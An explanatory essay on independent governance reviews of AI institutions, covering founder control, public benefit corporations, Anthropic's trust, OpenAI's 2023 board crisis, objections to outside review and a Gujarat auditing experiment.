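# Independent governance review of AI institutions

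## What founders control and what a governance review examines

In an independent governance review, people whom the founder does not control examine the arrangements for running an institution. The founder is the person, group or body that set up the institution and holds, or once held, the power to shape its rules. The reviewers read the constitution, share rights and funding agreements to work out who will be able to make which decisions and who could stop them.

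Who counts as a founder depends on the kind of institution. At an AI company such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the founders are the individuals who started the business. A charity's founder may be a donor, a company or a local council. Five universities and a public research council founded the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, in 2015. Member states founded the United Nations' scientific panel on AI through a General Assembly resolution in 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts as both a charity and a company because it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019.

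### Boards, duties and two legal forms

A board is the group with final legal responsibility for an institution. Its members are usually called directors, or trustees in a charity. Many American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director without giving a reason.

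A nonprofit has no owners, so its board answers to a mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the difference to a jury in May 2026, in testimony that The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The board oversees the staff and does not manage them, Schizer said, and one of its main jobs is to choose the chief executive, judge their work and dismiss them if they are not advancing the mission. (Schizer was a paid expert for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company. The judge dismissed Musk's claims later that month, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.)

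Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves and taking trouble over decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the institution's interests ahead of their own. They do not represent whoever appointed them. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, states in *The essential trustee* that trustees must act solely in the charity's interests, however they were appointed. A director whom the founder picked and can dismiss at short notice therefore has a legal duty to ignore the founder's wishes whenever they conflict with the institution's interests, though the director might not fulfil it.

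The public benefit corporation (PBC) is one of two legal forms that recur among AI institutions. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. To sue, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A director meets the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

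Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors on July 29, 2026. Investors had financed a private PBC on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the case. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving significant protection to boards that are informed and disinterested. That protection covers even a board that rarely puts the public first. Anthropic gives a similar reason for adding a second layer to its own structure, saying that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

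Anthropic's second layer is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019) explain in *Independence With a Purpose* that courts historically refused to enforce most such trusts because nobody had standing to complain. Delaware now allows them for any attainable purpose, with no time limit, but somebody must still be able to enforce the purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this right belongs to the company and to large, long-standing groups of its shareholders, the same parties the trustees are meant to check.

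### The powers a founder can hold

Founding authority is the set of powers a founder holds because it set up the institution. It has at least six parts: appointing and removing directors, voting shares, amending the rules, vetoing decisions, supplying money and controlling information. A founder can give up one of these powers and keep the others.

The same party often holds both the power to appoint and the power to amend. When Fife Council in Scotland set up a charity to run its sports centres in 2007, it made itself the charity's only member, which allowed it to change the rules and to appoint and dismiss every director. *What to watch out for* (2025), published by the Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, describes the case. OSCR would have preferred an impartial nominations committee to choose most of the directors, and less scope for the council to dismiss them. It still registered the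 charity because seven of the thirteen directors, including the chair, were to be independent of the council and the rules on conflicts of interest were clear. OSCR was judging how people would probably behave, as the council kept the legal power to undo these arrangements.

A control share carries votes or appointment rights but little or no claim on profits. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of such shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by the time the company went public in November 2026, this class let the trustees appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which let them choose the other three.

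A veto usually takes the form of a reserved matter, a decision that needs a named body's consent. Facebook set up a purpose trust in 2019 to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over removed posts. The company kept a right of consent over changes to the trust's investments and, according to Thomas and colleagues, the power to appoint further trustees. Governments sometimes go further and reserve a power to give orders. The statute that governed Scottish Natural Heritage, a conservation body, let a minister give it binding directions. OSCR, the Scottish charity regulator, told the body to remove the clause or lose its charitable status, and struck it off the register in April 2007 when it could not comply.

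Funding can give a founder influence over an institution even when the constitution grants none. After the financial crisis, Lloyds Banking Group proposed new terms to the four charitable foundations it funded, including a smaller share of its profits. Three accepted, but the Scottish foundation took independent legal and financial advice and refused, even though the bank was its main source of income. The Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, found that the foundation's trustees had acted within their powers. Four foundations are a small sample, but the result suggests that financial dependence pushes trustees towards accepting a funder's terms.

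Information is the easiest of the six to overlook. Directors meet occasionally and learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. Delaware law sensibly protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, but this also gives an executive who controls what reaches the board considerable control over its decisions.

An invented case shows how these forms of control can combine. Maria Lund founds the Lund Institute, a nonprofit company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After three years she resigns as chair and chief executive, and the institute announces a board of seven independent directors. Lund remains the company's only member, so she can replace all seven by signing a resolution. Her family foundation supplies four-fifths of the budget through a grant that comes up for renewal every December. The new chief executive, her former deputy, sends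 her the board papers a week before the directors see them. One October the directors plan to publish a critical report on a firm in which Lund has invested. She calls the chair and says she is worried about the institute's direction. The report is delayed until the new year, although she has not voted on it or threatened anyone.

INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* distinguishes three roles that people in young companies tend to hold at once: founder or owner, director, and executive. Lund gave up the director and executive roles, which are the ones with titles.

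### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were founders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The board governed the nonprofit and, through it, the for-profit company. No investor had a seat, not even Microsoft, which had put in $10 billion that year.

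On November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was out as chief executive and as a director. The board said it removed him because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that the news surprised Microsoft.

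Investors and employees spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. The same day, Microsoft's chief executive announced in a post that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at the company (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

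On Monday the staff wrote to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives nearly 670 of 700, which may be an earlier count. One of the signatories wrote that without the two men "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

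Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached an agreement in principle. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, neither with a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer and that the new board would oversee a review of what had happened. The board hired a law firm to conduct the review.

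The old board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, and no court or shareholder overruled it. But it lacked effective power, the ability to make the decision stick, because nearly everyone who did the company's work could leave together and had somewhere to go. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, implied that week that Microsoft could also carry on without OpenAI, describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", a line that *Silicon Valley is going wild over Satya Nadella's 'baller' comments* (Business Insider, 2024) later revisited. How hard Microsoft pushed is disputed. At the 2026 trial, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement but confirmed the plans to hire him and his staff (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

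The board had also lacked information for some time. McCauley testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner told the court that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Altman, also under oath, answered that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive anyone.

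This board handled its decision badly, so its defeat doesn't show that a board's legal powers count for nothing. It refused to give specific reasons for the dismissal, as PBS noted at the time, so staff and investors had little reason to support it. Sutskever had gathered evidence against Altman for months and then voted to bring him back. INSEAD Knowledge also faults the board's limited experience, though it lays much of the blame on the founders who had put such a board in place. A better-prepared board, with written reasons and a successor who had agreed to stay, might have held out, though nobody can know. But someone could have asked in October 2023 whether the board could survive using its main power, and governance reviews are meant to examine questions like that.

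### What counts as an independent governance review

A review is independent here only if the founder does not appoint the reviewing body, cannot dismiss it, and has no discretion over paying it. The body examines the institution's governing arrangements, and can do so before anything has gone wrong.

Several more familiar exercises sound similar to a governance review. A routine board evaluation, which the board normally commissions, assesses how well the directors work together under the existing rules. A misconduct investigation establishes what particular people did and whether they broke a rule. A financial audit checks whether the accounts fairly represent the organization's finances. Testing an AI model measures what the system can do and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI could have passed all four in the autumn of 2023 without anyone asking what would happen if the board dismissed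 the chief executive.

A Scottish case shows why the choice between a formal inquiry and a governance review matters. OSCR, the Scottish charity regulator, had received a series of complaints about the National Trust for Scotland, a heritage charity. It found that the charity's board and council had 87 members between them, that more than 100 other people advised on panels and committees, and that it was unclear which body decided what. A formal inquiry into each complaint would have left that structure in place. The regulator instead urged the charity to bring forward a review of its structure, and the reviewers recommended a single board of at most fifteen trustees.

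A full review tests five things:

- Legal form: what kind of legal person the institution is, and who can go to court if it abandons its purpose.
- The board: who appoints the directors, who can remove them, and who can overrule them.
- Delegations: the written grants of power from the board to a committee or an executive, including their limits, the duty to report back, and the way to withdraw them.
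- Conflict controls: what happens when a decision-maker has a stake in the outcome or owes loyalty to two bodies. A dual director, who sits on the board of both a controlling body and the company it controls, has this problem permanently.
- Transition: the dated steps by which the founder's powers pass to a lasting governing body.

Founders tend to be vague about how their control will end. Altman testified that Musk, in OpenAI's early years, wanted total control of any for-profit company and promised to reduce it over time. Altman did not believe him because he had seen how rarely leaders of successful start-ups give up power. The co-founders asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died while controlling it. By Altman's account, Musk said he had not thought about it much, and that the company might pass to his children.

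## The argument for outside review and the objections to it

Founders have good reasons to design an institution themselves. They know what it is for, and at the beginning hardly anyone else cares. The argument for having outsiders test the design anyway has four premises:

1. The founder has a personal interest in the institution's rules.
2. Those rules affect what the institution later does.
3. Directors whom the founder chose will not reliably correct bad rules.
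4. Outsiders can find faults in the rules, and get them repaired, at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, someone outside the founder's control should test a design before it becomes hard to change. Most of the serious objections are to the fourth.

### Founders have interests in the design

A founder who writes an institution's rules is deciding how much power to keep, how much money to make and who will get the credit. Even a founder who sincerely believes the mission is safest in their own hands will write much the same rules as one who likes being in charge.

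Political theorists have studied this problem in national constitutions. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), Elster argued that a specially convened assembly should write a constitution, rather than an ordinary legislature, because legislators tend to favour the legislature. He sorted the motives of constitution-writers into interest, passion and reason, defining reason as an impartial concern for the long-term common good. On this view, a good process leaves as little room as possible for interest and passion.

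The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 knew they might be creating offices for themselves. Benjamin Franklin pointed out that some of the younger delegates would probably sit in the new Senate, and that if the convention recommended lucrative posts, people could accuse it of "having carved out places for ourselves". Vermeule (2012) includes the remark in a footnote to *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, an essay that otherwise attacks the idea that people should never judge their own case. Franklin's colleagues could at least only guess which of them would hold office, whereas the founder of a company usually knows who its first chief executive will be.

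Nobody has found a way to eliminate self-interest from constitution-writing. *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting* (2008) criticises liberal theorists for accepting bargaining and passion only grudgingly, though both are inevitable, and Jon Elster later revised his own early position. France tried a strict remedy in May 1791, when its constituent assembly barred its members from the next legislature. This removed the temptation to write rules that would benefit them as legislators, but it also excluded the people with the most experience of government. The constitution lasted less than a year, though mostly for other reasons. Outside review is a milder remedy because the founder still writes the rules and can hold office under them.

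### Whether the design changes conduct

Reviewing an institution's rules would waste money if the rules made no difference. A report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and the public interest, gives some support to the view that they make none. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three companies that all promise to benefit humanity but have different legal structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI was first a nonprofit, then a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust.

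Lévesque compared each company's structure with what the company had done. She found that Google DeepMind, which has no special protection for its mission, doesn't stand out from the other two, as it should if structure mattered a great deal. All three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and it still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in this position has to keep investors willing to fund it. In *Coming Soon*, the notice that announced the report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' missions further, although listed companies must also disclose more and activists can buy their shares.

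These findings could mean that structure is useless against financial pressure, or that these particular structures are weak. Three companies are too few to tell, and none of them combined strong legal protection for its mission with freedom from outside investors, the case that would settle the matter. It is also impossible to observe how OpenAI would have behaved if it had started as an ordinary company.

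Other evidence suggests that the structures are weak. But people spend a lot of effort trying to change governance rules, which would be odd if the rules did nothing. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI tried in 2025 to curb the power of its mission-minded directors and found it difficult because Delaware and California regulated it as a nonprofit. They also point to Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, commercial firms that have no outside investors and are controlled by a mission-led body. The existence of these firms doesn't prove that they keep to their missions, but the way their founders or later owners arranged the ownership lets them avoid the pressure that Lévesque blames.

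Lévesque's report is therefore better evidence about what a review should cover than about whether to hold one. A reviewer who reads the constitution but ignores the funding will miss the most likely threat to the constitution. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* makes a similar point about OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit now appoints the company's whole board, which formally preserves control of the mission, but other changes give the company more freedom to pursue profit.

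### Boards that the founder chose

Directors might be able to fix a bad design themselves, if they are willing to stand up to the person who brought them in. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), which defines co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If a new chief executive inherits a board of ten and six of the seats later change hands, co-option is 0.6. The reasoning is that chief executives have a lot of influence over who joins the board, even when the board or the shareholders formally choose, and that new directors feel some loyalty in return.

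The study used data on American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010. As co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. Their pay rose without becoming more closely tied to performance. The companies also invested more, which CFA Institute (2015), in a summary for investors, interprets as a sign that boards were more willing to approve what the chief executive proposed.

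Directors count as independent if they do not work for the company or do significant business with it. Coles and colleagues found that the share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better guide to how well the board monitored the chief executive than the usual measure, which counts every independent director. A board can therefore meet the normal standard of independence and still be reluctant to challenge the chief executive.

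Cause and effect are hard to separate in this study because it used existing companies. Successful chief executives stay longer, so more directors arrive after them. The researchers controlled for length of service and still found the effect, though they could not control for everything. Most of these chief executives were also hired managers rather than founders. At a young company, nearly every director arrives with the founder or later, so co-option is close to its maximum of 1 and can't be used to tell whether a board is timid.

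A later study, *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, found that companies with more co-opted directors produced more innovation, as measured by patents and citations. It attributes this to chief executives taking more technical risks when a bad year will not get them dismissed. Like the earlier study, it found that pay and dismissal depended less on performance at these companies, but the two studies differ on whether this is good. An AI institution might reasonably want a board that tolerates failed experiments, but it would still need somebody else to check the rules.

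Directors of a founder-led institution can act against its founders, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 when it dismissed one and demoted another. The premise of the argument for outside review is only that directors often won't. A bad governance design is also harder for them to correct than a bad chief executive, because the design gives them their seats.

### "Impartial judges cost more than they are worth"

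Vermeule, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, thinks people are far too quick to invoke the maxim that nobody should be judge in their own case. American public law routinely violates it. Members of Congress set their own salaries, federal judges decide whether they are too biased to hear a case, and many agencies bring prosecutions and then rule on them. Vermeule argues that there are often good reasons for these arrangements, and that a conflict of interest is never enough to condemn one. One also has to ask whether anyone impartial is available and what the drawbacks of using them would be.

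Impartial review takes money and time. At local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines until the last rounds because the organisers can't afford referees for every match. Impartial reviewers may also know less about the decision. People with a stake in a decision have the most reason to inform themselves about it, while courts keep jurors impartial partly by making sure they know nothing about the case. People with a stake are also more likely to act, a tendency Vermeule calls institutional energy.

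The most serious drawback of outside review is that it can reduce an institution's independence. The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention worried about letting members of Congress set their own pay, but they worried more about letting the states do it. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", Alexander Hamilton told them. Any outsider who can judge an institution can use that power to control it. A government that reviews an AI company's design may also be the company's customer and regulator, and may have its own views about who should run the company.

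Sometimes no impartial judge exists. Reformers want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but politicians have to create the commissions, and they can rig them at the start or attack them later. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the state's commission, and the governor accused the chair of favouring the other party. A founder who sets up a review of their own design, or a rival who lobbies for one, is in much the same position as those politicians.

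Vermeule's argument is good, but most of it concerns who should make the final decision. An outside review can leave that decision with the founder and the board. They keep their knowledge and energy, and lose only the chance to decide without outside review. Vermeule himself recommends this kind of compromise. The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention let each house of Congress expel its own members, because an outside body with that power could have destroyed the house's independence, but they required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not abuse it. He calls such measures substitute protections, and advises designers to keep adding precautions until the next one would do more harm than it prevents.

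That advice can be written as a rough test. Let *p* be the chance that the design has a serious fault, *r* the chance that a review finds the fault and gets it repaired, *L* the loss the fault would otherwise cause, and *C* the full cost of the review, including delay and the staff's time. The review is worth holding if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review of the Lund Institute would cost $300,000, that there is a one in five chance of a serious fault, and that there is a one in three chance (*r*) that the review would lead to its repair. The review then pays for itself only if the fault would do more than $4.5 million of damage. A review might well not be worth the cost for a small research charity. It would be worth it for a company with hundreds of employees, billions of dollars of other people's money and a product that could harm strangers, even if the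 odds were much less favourable. People know least about *r*, and the best guide to it is the record of reviews in other sectors.

The tennis example also supports selective reviews. Organisers who can't afford a referee for every match still pay for one in the final. Vermeule adds that players' calls become more self-serving towards the end of a match, when they have less to gain from each other's future goodwill. Founders may face the same temptation shortly before a sale or a stock market listing.

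### "Founders know the mission best and care about it most"

Someone who has spent ten years building an institution will notice things that a visiting lawyer won't. A reviewer may also prefer familiar arrangements to good ones. The usual advice on corporate governance comes from for-profit companies, and a reviewer who applied it mechanically to an AI safety charity could do harm. The founder will have to live with the result after the reviewer has left.

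These are good reasons to make the founder the main witness in a review, but weaker reasons to make the founder the only judge. A founder can know the mission well without knowing how boards fail, and most founders have set up only one institution. Much of a review also tests what will happen when the founder is wrong, ill, dead or working elsewhere. The founder's knowledge and commitment will be of little help then, unless they have somehow been built into the rules.

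The objection also depends on what the mission is. A founder who opens a museum for their own clock collection has the best claim to say what the museum is for, but a founder who promises to benefit humanity has made a promise about other people, who may disagree about what benefits them. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* similarly argues that companies that want to serve the public interest must leave room for the public to dispute what that interest is, and that public meetings and consultations aimed at agreement are not enough. A governance review can't settle such disputes, but it can establish whether anyone outside the company has a way to raise them.

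### "Investors and courts already discipline founders"

Investors in a private company have lawyers, see the documents before they pay and can refuse to invest. They are often better than any reviewer at spotting a founder who wants to keep control without being accountable for results. They also have strong reason to demand changes to a governance design that threatens the company's value.

Investors protect their investment, and they protect the mission only when the two coincide. The usual worry about mission-driven companies is that directors will give in to investors, business partners and employees who own shares. The *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence* calls this "amoral drift" and identifies signs of it in Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI. Investor pressure therefore corrects waste and incompetence but may make drift worse. It is also weak where the founders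 hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's do on general shareholder matters.

Courts act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, usually after the damage is done, and they rule on whether the directors broke the law. A poorly designed governance structure is generally legal, and in Delaware only large shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances competing interests.

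Regulators could fill some of this gap, but in the United States they mostly have not done so for AI companies. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In the critical commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) notes that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority will receive the reports or be able to impose penalties. The commitment therefore depends on the quality of the boards, which nobody outside the companies is required to examine.

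This objection holds for some institutions. A charity with an active regulator, several funders and a broad membership that can change the rules already has people checking its design, so a review would add little.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter raise a more worrying objection than the earlier ones, which treat review as unnecessary or expensive. They suggest that people who protect a mission from investors can damage the mission itself. They studied directors and trustees who choose their own successors, answer to nobody else and can override investors, and call them self-appointed mission guardians. Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended. They name this danger after the ice cream company where they think it first happened.

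Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board, on which it filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors elected one another and their successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever was primarily responsible for finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

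This arrangement worked without open conflict for about twenty years. By the board's account, it also changed what the business did. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would go against the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

The fight was over Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. A new version of the licence excluded those territories, but Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter say he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a business to refuse customers based on where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew his licence when it expired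 at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board disowned that sentence in a statement to NBC.

Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the board and its parent company went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, so the directors' attempt to stop some of those sales at the end of that year had the opposite effect. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses into a separate company. That December Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for directors and removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

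Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second case, because it nearly destroyed the company and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left. Fried and Reiter add that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because a large enough majority of its stockholders can remove its trustees, a power that also makes the trustees less able to defend the mission.

Two cases are a thin basis for naming a risk, as Fried and Reiter partly concede. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They put the harm to investors at billions of dollars of lost market value, but Unilever had other troubles in that period, including a failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. They argue that the board went beyond its powers because the company's historical mission covered farming, the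 environment and philanthropy and had to be nonpartisan. But the company's articles also committed it to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and a director could honestly read that as covering the West Bank.

Others blame the parent company. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) uses Ben & Jerry's to argue that the law leaves a mission-led subsidiary exposed to mistreatment by its only shareholder. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing David Stever, Ben & Jerry's chief executive, for supporting the company's political activism (Fortune, 2026). On this view, the guardians had too little power, because Unilever could hand over the Israeli business regardless of what they decided.

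On both readings, the design had the same fault. The licence concerned both brand integrity, which was the board's responsibility, and operations, which were Unilever's, and the arrangement had no quick way to settle which of them should prevail. Shareholders could not remove a director, directors had no term limits, and the mission's wording was broad enough to support either side. An outside reviewer in 2000 could have found all of this by asking what would happen if the board and Unilever disagreed about a licence. Unilever's lawyers presumably saw some of it, but their client wanted to close the deal.

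The case therefore supports reviewing designs, but it also shows why reviewers should be careful about what they recommend. A reviewer who finds a founder too powerful may propose handing the power to independent guardians, who could be just as impossible to remove. Reviewers have little opportunity to overreach themselves if they examine a design, publish the findings and leave. A reviewer who keeps a permanent veto has become another guardian and should also be subject to review.

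### When the argument holds

The argument for outside review is strong for some institutions and weak for others. It depends on five conditions.

- **The founder holds powers that others cannot easily take back.** If the members can change the rules by an ordinary vote, they can correct a mistake when they notice it. If the founder has a permanent class of shares, or the rules need the founder's consent to amend, they can't.
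- **People who did not agree to the design would suffer from its failure.** Unilever chose its risk in 2000 and had the money to bear it. People whom an AI system harms have usually signed nothing and had no chance to negotiate.
- **Existing checks leave a gap.** A review should begin with what investors, regulators, members and courts already do, and concentrate on the rest.
- **A better-placed judge is available.** The reviewer doesn't have to be free of all bias, only less interested than the founder in who ends up with power, and well enough informed to understand the institution. If the only candidates are a competitor and a government department that buys the product, the founder's own judgment may be the lesser evil.
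- **The design can still change.** Once investors have paid for particular rights and employees hold shares whose value depends on them, every correction takes something away from somebody. Before that, a founder can often fix a fault by rewriting a paragraph.

Large AI companies with lasting founder control easily meet the first two conditions, and in the United States they probably meet the third. The last two are harder to meet. Founders have the least time and money for a review in the early years, when it would do the most good. Few people know enough about an AI company to review it without having worked for, invested in or competed with one.

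## What makes a reviewer independent, and what gives it power

If nearly everyone able to review an AI company has some connection with the industry, a founder can't find an independent reviewer simply by looking for someone with no past. It is more useful to ask how much control the founder has over the review. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Who appoints the reviewer?
2. Who pays, and can they change the amount once they have seen the work?
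3. Who sets the terms of reference, the list of matters the reviewer is to examine?
4. Which documents and people may the reviewer see?
5. Who decides what to publish, and when?
6. Who can end the review?

A founder can pay for a review without controlling it if the full payment is a fixed sum made before the work begins, because the founder then can't use money to reward a favorable report or punish a critical one. Monthly payments, or the prospect of more work next year, would let the founder do both.

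Narrow terms of reference can help a founder as much as a friendly reviewer can. Suppose Maria Lund, the founder in the invented case of the Lund Institute, commissions a review of how well her seven directors work together. An honest reviewer could interview all seven, read three years of minutes and never look at the clause that lets her replace them by signing a resolution.

A reviewer needs access to people as well as documents. Former employees often know the most about how a founder uses power, but some have signed agreements not to discuss it, so the reviewer needs the founder to release them from those agreements. A founder can fairly ask to see a draft of the review, correct errors and remove trade secrets, but a founder who receives the only copy can publish just the flattering parts.

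People tend to forget the last question because founders seldom need to dismiss a reviewer. They can let the reviewer's contract run out or move the work to another company in the group.

If a founder controls the reviewer's appointment or pay, or can end the review, the reviewer depends on the founder, whatever the review is called. The other three answers determine how much even an independent reviewer can find out and tell others.

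### The auditors of Gujarat

The clearest evidence that these arrangements change what reviewers report comes from an experiment at factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under a High Court scheme dating from 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute must send a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

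The formal safeguards were strict. The board recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose certification. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The board's staff thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and mostly just filed them.

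The researchers and the board took all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
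- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

*d* = (*a* − *b*) / *s*

Here *a* is the auditor's reading, *b* is the reading from the repeat visit, and *s* is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how much they vary between factories. They averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor who matched the repeat visits exactly scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero.

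Under the old system, 29% of audit readings were false passes, meaning the auditor reported a level within the legal limit but the repeat visit found one above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories under the new system then cut their pollution, which a survey about six months after the last audits found was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than in the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

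The new system led the same audit firms to report more truthfully, rather than attracting more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's work at one group of factories with its work at the other, the difference remained. In the same season, a firm could report truthfully at one factory and untruthfully at another, depending on who had chosen it and who was paying.

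The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each one needs the others. Higher pay without checks leaves room for bribes, checks alone don't stop a factory from rehiring an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. They inferred this rather than measuring it, but it suggests that a founder who gets five of the six answers right may still end up with a dependent reviewer.

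### Applying the experiment to governance

Founders who want a credible review usually look for a distinguished person with a reputation for integrity. Such a reputation helps, but it doesn't make up for a bad arrangement for choosing and paying the reviewer. The Gujarat auditors had qualifications, certificates and rotation limits, yet a large share of their readings were false when the client chose and paid them.

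A central fund would also work outside Gujarat. Several AI institutions could pay fixed sums into a fund run by a body that none of them controls, and that body could pick each reviewer from a list. The Lund Institute would pay its $300,000 before anyone knew the reviewer's name, and could not get the money back if it disliked the report.

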